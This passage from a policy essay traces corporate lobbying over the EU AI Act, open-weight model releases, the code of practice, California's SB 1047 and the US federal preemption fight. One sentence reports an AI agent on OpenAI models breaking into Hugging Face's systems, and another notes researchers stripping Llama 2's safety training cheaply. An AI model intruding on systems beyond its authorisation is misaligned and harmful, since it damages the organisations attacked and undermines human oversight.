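Smaller Llama models probably miss the exemption too, because of their licence. To qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and distribute it, but Meta's requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. The European Commission treats businesses that adapt a model as developers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which hardly any customer could afford.

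### OpenAI's lobbying in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI had tried to keep its models out of the high-risk category from the start. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page white paper, which Time obtained and published. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It objected to an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk for generating text or images that people might mistake for human work. It also wanted to update models for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and asked for exceptions covering tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would check.

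The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put general models in a new category, foundation models, rather than treating them as high-risk. This category had a shorter list of duties on risk assessment, illegal content and copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded that the company "got what they asked for". Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, so the documents do not show whose lobbying worked. Anna Makanju was in charge of OpenAI's dealings with governments throughout, but the article does not mention her, and her part is unclear.

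In public, OpenAI was asking for more regulation. A month before the article appeared, Altman had proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license powerful models. In the same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark. The company's public calls for regulation and its white paper are compatible in principle, since the proposed licence was for models above a certain level of capability and the white paper was about GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2. But the white paper also presented OpenAI's own safeguards as a reason for lighter treatment. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, pointed out that the company boasted of these measures and then resisted making them a legal minimum. Supporting an American agency that nobody had yet drafted was also much easier than supporting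 a European law that was nearly finished.

### The fight over foundation models

Other companies thought even the shorter list went too far. On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus published an open letter against the Parliament's text. Cédric O helped organise it, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed it. The signatories warned that regulating foundation models heavily, regardless of their use, would drive innovative companies out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a body of experts.

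Mistral, which O was advising, was then a few months old. In November its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the Act had begun as a product safety law and that a foundation model is a component without a purpose of its own. Governments ban malware, he said, but do not regulate the programming language C, which can be used to write it. He argued that if the law set strict standards for applications, their makers would demand reliable models, and model developers would have to compete to supply them. O warned that the Act could kill the company.

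Mensch's comparison was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it fits current models poorly. Unlike C, a capable model can write malware for a criminal who cannot program. Market pressure also corrects only the faults that customers care about. A bank will insist that a model gets its figures right, but it has little reason to check whether the model could help somebody else make a biological weapon.

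By October the Parliament and the member states were close to agreeing on tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then refused to accept any binding rules for foundation models, and on 10 November the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. About a week later the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the proposal, developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, and would at first face no penalties. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said Mistral was defending its business and not the public interest.

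The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after three days of talks. It kept the tiers, set the threshold at 10²⁵ and eased the rules for open-source models. France held out for further concessions until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. On 26 February Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and offer its models to cloud customers. The same day, Mistral launched a new flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act in the Parliament, said that the talk of European champions now looked like a front for American big tech. The deal made the appeal to European independence harder to take seriously, but it does not prove that Mistral had argued in bad faith, since the stake was small and a young company needs a way to reach customers.

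O's personal influence is hard to measure. He had co-organised the letter and sat on the French government's AI committee, and France took a position very close to Mistral's. But President Macron wanted a French AI champion anyway, and Germany had its own in Aleph Alpha, which pressed a similar case in Berlin. The three governments also lost on the main point, because the Act places binding duties, backed by fines, on developers of general-purpose models. Mistral did benefit from the threshold, which the Commission said in December 2023 would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but the idea of tiers came before the November paper. O can take some credit for France's resistance and the concessions it won, but much less for the shape of the law.

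### The argument over open weights

The concessions for open-source models drew on an older dispute, in which two future policy chiefs, Irene Solaiman and Jack Clark, had worked on the same side. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which Solaiman, Clark and colleagues wrote about the experiment that year, reported no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by a partner at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but it could work only if nobody else built one, and two graduate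 students had already published a copy in August.

Solaiman later argued that "open" and "closed" were too crude. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, her 2023 paper, describes six levels of access: a developer can keep a model private, release it in stages, let people use it on a website, let programmers connect their own software to it, allow downloads, or publish everything, including the training data and code. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders study and improve the model but gives the developer less control over misuse. Solaiman did not recommend one level for all models. The scheme helps in reading the Act because Llama, which people often call open source, is at the fifth level, not the sixth.

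Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, hosts models and data for developers. In July 2023 it joined GitHub, Creative Commons and other groups in proposing changes to the draft Act. They asked legislators to confirm that sharing open-source components in a public repository would not by itself make a volunteer subject to the law, to permit limited testing in real conditions, and to set requirements for foundation models in proportion to how people develop and use them. They were concerned that research collectives have no compliance staff. They won part of what they asked for, as open-source developers below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The remaining rules were complicated enough that when they took effect, Hugging Face's site carried a guide for developers, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU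 AI Act's Rules* (2025).

Nick Clegg made Meta's case for open models. When the company released Llama 2 in July 2023, he argued that outside researchers would find flaws that Meta's own staff had missed, and that a few large companies should not control such an important technology. He thought the fears about AI went beyond the evidence, and called the models of the time "quite stupid". By November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies, he was also arguing that American open models would keep the world from building on Chinese ones. Meta could afford to release its models openly because it earns its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business model.

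The main objection is that a developer cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, in work they called *BadLlama*. Clegg answered that the model could not do much harm even without its safeguards. That was a fair reply in 2023, but it depends on the model being weak, so it becomes less convincing with each more capable release. Closed models do not guarantee safety either. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

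Meta has retreated from Clegg's position and now decides for each model whether to make it open. In July 2025, half a year after Clegg left the job, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, but said it hoped to open future versions.

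### Who signed the code of practice

The Act's duties for model developers are short and general. A voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must persuade the Commission that their own methods of complying are adequate.

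Mistral was the first leading developer to say it would sign. OpenAI followed on 11 July, on condition that the member states' AI Board approved the text, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI used its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, to launch a programme for selling its technology to European governments and businesses. Anthropic gave the warmest endorsement, on 21 July, saying that the code matched its own principles of transparency, safety and accountability. Much of the safety chapter resembled what Anthropic already did, so signing required comparatively little change. Brad Smith said only that Microsoft would probably sign once it had read the documents. Microsoft and IBM were among the first 26 signatories that Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August.

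Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, contained measures that went far beyond the Act, and would hold back both frontier models in Europe and the companies hoping to build on them. He had a point about the scope. For example, the safety chapter generally expects signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, while Article 55 requires testing without specifying who must do it. Uncertainty is a less clear reason to refuse, since a company outside the code has less idea of what the Commission will accept. The chapter's requirements for monitoring a model after release are also awkward for a company that publishes weights, but Mistral, which does so too, signed the code.

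Kent Walker had similar complaints but chose to sign. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, he welcomed improvements to the final version but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He was specifically worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets (China Daily, 2025). Google presumably decided that it could argue about these more effectively as a signatory. It also had a practical incentive to sign, because observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

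Meta had still not signed when the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Nvidia or Hugging Face as signatories.

### The changes of 2026

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Kaplan cited their letter when he refused to sign the code. Mensch signed the letter in the same month that Mistral signed the code, which suggests that Mistral wanted the duties delayed but did not expect to avoid them.

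The companies got about half of what they asked for in the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The schedule for model developers' duties did not change. The Commission's AI Office gained wider powers and now supervises certain systems that a developer builds on its own model. Osborne Clarke lists exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance.

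Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days earlier, describes how the company adapted its safety and security practices to the EU rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected Europe and what they had changed since, even though both companies had signed the code. The office is small for the job, with 38 people on its AI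 safety team in July, and has said it prefers technical discussions to penalties.

Google, Microsoft and Mistral had argued that the law should focus on risky uses and regulate the underlying models lightly. Because of the delay, however, a company that uses a general-purpose model to sort job applicants does not have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027, while a company that develops a new model can be fined before then for neglecting its duties under the Act. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance.

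## SB 1047, later state laws and federal preemption

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act, so its first rules for frontier models came from the states. California's legislature was the first to pass a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold, at a cost of over $100 million. It also applied to companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. The bill covered developers that did business in California, even if they were based elsewhere.

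### What SB 1047 required and who opposed it

Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties, or a disaster such as a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to undergo a yearly outside audit and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation led to deaths or serious damage, the state could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

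Wiener softened the bill in August. At Anthropic's suggestion, he removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. He also dropped a planned state agency.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hank Dempsey, who led its state policy work, offered support in July 2024 if Wiener amended the bill. On 21 August Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote to Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain |
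| OpenAI | Opposed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August that rules for frontier models should be federal and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California |
| Meta | Opposed. Rob Sherman, a vice president of policy, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would endanger open models and rely on standards that did not exist |
| Google | Opposed, warning of harm to AI development in California |
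| Microsoft | Belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill |
| IBM and Hugging Face | Belonged to the AI Alliance, a group promoting open AI that IBM and Meta had launched and that opposed the bill |

Membership of a trade body is weak evidence of a company's position, since members often disagree with the body's letters. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was awkward because Altman had called for a licensing agency, and the bill did not even require a licence. Wiener replied to Kwon that Congress had not acted, and that leaving California would not help a company avoid the bill if it still wanted customers there. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, someone other than the policy chief signed the company's main letter on the bill.

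Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection was close to IBM's precision regulation. Size seems to have mattered less to him, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid the release of dangerous models or create new liability for the harm they do, and those provisions were probably more important reasons for the veto. Eight Democratic members of Congress had also asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, and Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* attributes the decision partly to OpenAI's lobbyists.

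### The case for federal preemption

Congress can preempt state law in several ways. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their own rules, even if Congress has written none. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal standard. If Congress required a yearly audit of frontier developers and Massachusetts required a review every four months, a developer would have to do both under a floor but only the audit under a ceiling. If Congress instead passed only a moratorium, the developer would have to do neither.

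Supporters of preemption usually begin with the cost of complying with different state laws. State legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills and passed dozens, and a startup selling hiring software nationwide may have to work with several definitions of the same term. This argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, which only California, New York and Illinois had by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them. The three laws are similar, and their main duties fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers.

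The risks are also national. A cyberattack can cross state lines, and federal agencies have the classified information needed to test for some dangers. Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not have to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But a state can require a developer to publish its safety plan without having any classified information. OpenAI also argued, in a letter to Newsom, that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if inconsistent rules slowed their American rivals. Those companies might ignore a federal law too, so this is an argument for keeping rules consistent and costs down, whether the rules are state or federal.

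The weakest premise is that Congress will do better. It could fund expert testers and write one rule for everyone, but it had passed no replacement for the laws that companies wanted it to override. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Data privacy is a discouraging precedent, since Congress debated a national law for years and never passed one.

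### The attempts of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Under these proposals, companies would voluntarily work with the federal government on testing and in return get relief from state AI laws. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models the same month.

The House of Representatives went further in May, when it put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. This is evidence of the companies' position, but not of the personal views of Kent Walker, Brad Smith or Joel Kaplan. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote in The New York Times that it was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates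 the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted for removal.

Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and gave up in early December for lack of support. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Despite the order, states were regulating AI more six months later than before it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

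### Reverse federalism

With Congress deadlocked, Chris Lehane turned to the states. Under the strategy he calls "reverse federalism", a few large states pass matching AI laws, which become a national standard in practice and a model for Congress. OpenAI (2025) had hinted at it in an August letter on California's safety bill, praising the state for "creating a national model for states to follow". Lehane told Politico that a federal law would still be better, but that large Democratic states were going to regulate anyway and the only question was how. He was copying the technology industry's approach to privacy, where lobbyists had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy campaigners thought those laws heavily favored the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

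Lehane concentrated on governors, who he said were very aware that their states might lose AI business under a strict law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

| Law or bill | What it does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, signed September 2025 | Requires a published safety plan and incident reports; protects whistleblowers | Lobbied to soften it, supported it late | Endorsed it before it passed |
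| RAISE Act, New York, signed December 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Pressed for California's terms, supported the result | Supported the final version |
| SB 3444, Illinois, proposed 2026 | Would shield developers from liability for very large harms | Supported | Opposed |
| SB 315, Illinois, enacted 2026 | Adds a yearly outside audit to the California and New York duties | Endorsed | Had backed SB 3261, a rival bill with auditable safety plans |
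| Massachusetts Senate bill, 2026 | Would require outside evaluations at least every 120 days, and a yearly audit | Opposed the evaluations, supported audits | Supported |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most over SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected a developer from liability even if its model contributed to 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) rejects "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier support for the bill.

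OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 was another real concession. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, had expected the company to push Illinois towards the California and New York model, which has no audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked haphazard and that its approach in Illinois looked more like a "deliberate reset". Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him the year before over his work on SB 53.

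OpenAI still wanted a single national standard, but accepted a stricter one than in 2025. In July Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond safety plans, incident reports and audits. In September he wrote that aligning the laws did not mean freezing them, and endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Newsom signed two of the four, according to The Next Web.

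Anthropic treats state laws as steps towards stricter ones. It supported disclosure in California, then auditable safety plans in Illinois, then frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts. If Congress eventually copies the states, it will have stricter laws to copy. But until then, laws will vary more between states, which OpenAI wants to avoid.

### The Massachusetts bill

An Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan and makes the disclosures the law requires. The Massachusetts evaluators would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage. They would publish their findings, but the state could not use those findings to stop development.

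Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly check of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay models that defend against cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The evaluations would take up engineers' time, but any delay would probably be short because the state could not block a release over the findings. The comparison also partly supports the bill, because a car with a failing engine can pass a check of its lights and wipers.

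Google also opposed the provision, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic called the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Lehane's September post said OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. The bill's yearly audit is close to the Illinois one, and he did not mention the 120-day evaluations, so this was not clearly a change of mind.

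By early December 2026 the legislature had not decided. The House had rejected the AI language twice, once in committee and once as an amendment, MASSterList reported. It passed its own version of the bill, a large economic development package, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. The Senate passed a version with the AI provisions later that month, and negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July. The bill dies if they have not agreed by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

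### Preemption terms in 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years and, unlike the 2025 moratorium, includes federal rules. The time limit makes preemption less risky, because states could legislate again if the federal rules proved weak. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lehane called the draft a productive step forward, with many provisions worth supporting.

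On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both published terms for preemption in June. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the three state laws, give a federal testing body a formal role, and then override state laws that cover the same frontier risks. Federal law would be a ceiling only for frontier safety, and states would keep control of areas such as child safety, electricity and AI education. OpenAI now offers much more in return for preemption than it did in 2025, when it sought relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

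Anthropic opposes federal preemption of any state law until a federal law matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, including outside evaluation. Even then, it wants preemption to cover only the tasks that Congress has explicitly taken over, with courts resolving doubtful cases in favour of the states. Under this proposal, if criminals used a model to break into a hospital's network and the hospital sued the developer under state negligence law, the developer could not defeat the claim merely by showing that it had followed the federal rules. OpenAI rejects blanket protection from liability but does not rule out narrower protection.

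### Election money

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million through several super PACs focused on state races. State legislators write the laws that preemption would override, so Meta was preparing in case Congress did not act. According to Politico, super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

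In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political non-profit run by Republican and Democratic strategists. The group supports transparency rules and chip export controls, and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic described this as inviting more scrutiny of companies like itself. The group's views on preemption closely match Anthropic's.

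OpenAI's case is less clear. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helps to fund, campaigns for federal preemption. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that the company has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and has no visibility into Leading the Future's operations. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares the super PAC's work with Lehane's state campaign. The two efforts conflict most obviously in New York. OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, but Leading the Future spent well over $1 million against the law's lead sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

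Brockman may have acted alone, and OpenAI may still have benefited, since a legislator who watches a colleague face a million dollars of hostile advertising may hesitate to sponsor a strict bill. Spending shows how much donors care and roughly which outcome they want. It is much weaker evidence of which specific provisions they support, because a super PAC backs candidates, and it may have chosen a candidate who opposes state AI laws partly because that candidate was likely to win. An executive's donation does not establish the company's position, though it gives outsiders a good reason to ask about it.

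### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). OpenAI had been preparing since August for a harsher political climate in Washington. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that two days before the vote, Lehane described a campaign for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. The company would also propose state laws giving residents a say over data centres, which it wanted people to call "AI compute campuses".

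In the essay on the 2028 election that he published that week, Lehane told presidential candidates that they should have answers on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. He recommended a "third path" between letting AI advance without limits and leaving it in the hands of a "self-appointed elite". In his sharpest warning, he imagined Democratic candidates raising their hands at an early event to support a moratorium on building data centres, and the United States losing its lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. He said that this could become the 2028 equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

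Lehane supported the argument with his own polling, in which 66% of voters wanted AI development to continue and 24% wanted a pause. But the 66% includes the 53% of voters who also wanted stronger safeguards. In total, 77% wanted either stronger safeguards or a pause, which is a better argument for regulation than for building quickly.

Democratic control does not guarantee a federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that Trump, whose administration wants light regulation, could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need Republican votes for strict safety rules. Many Republicans would probably ask for preemption in return, and the two companies' terms differ on how much preemption Democrats should concede.
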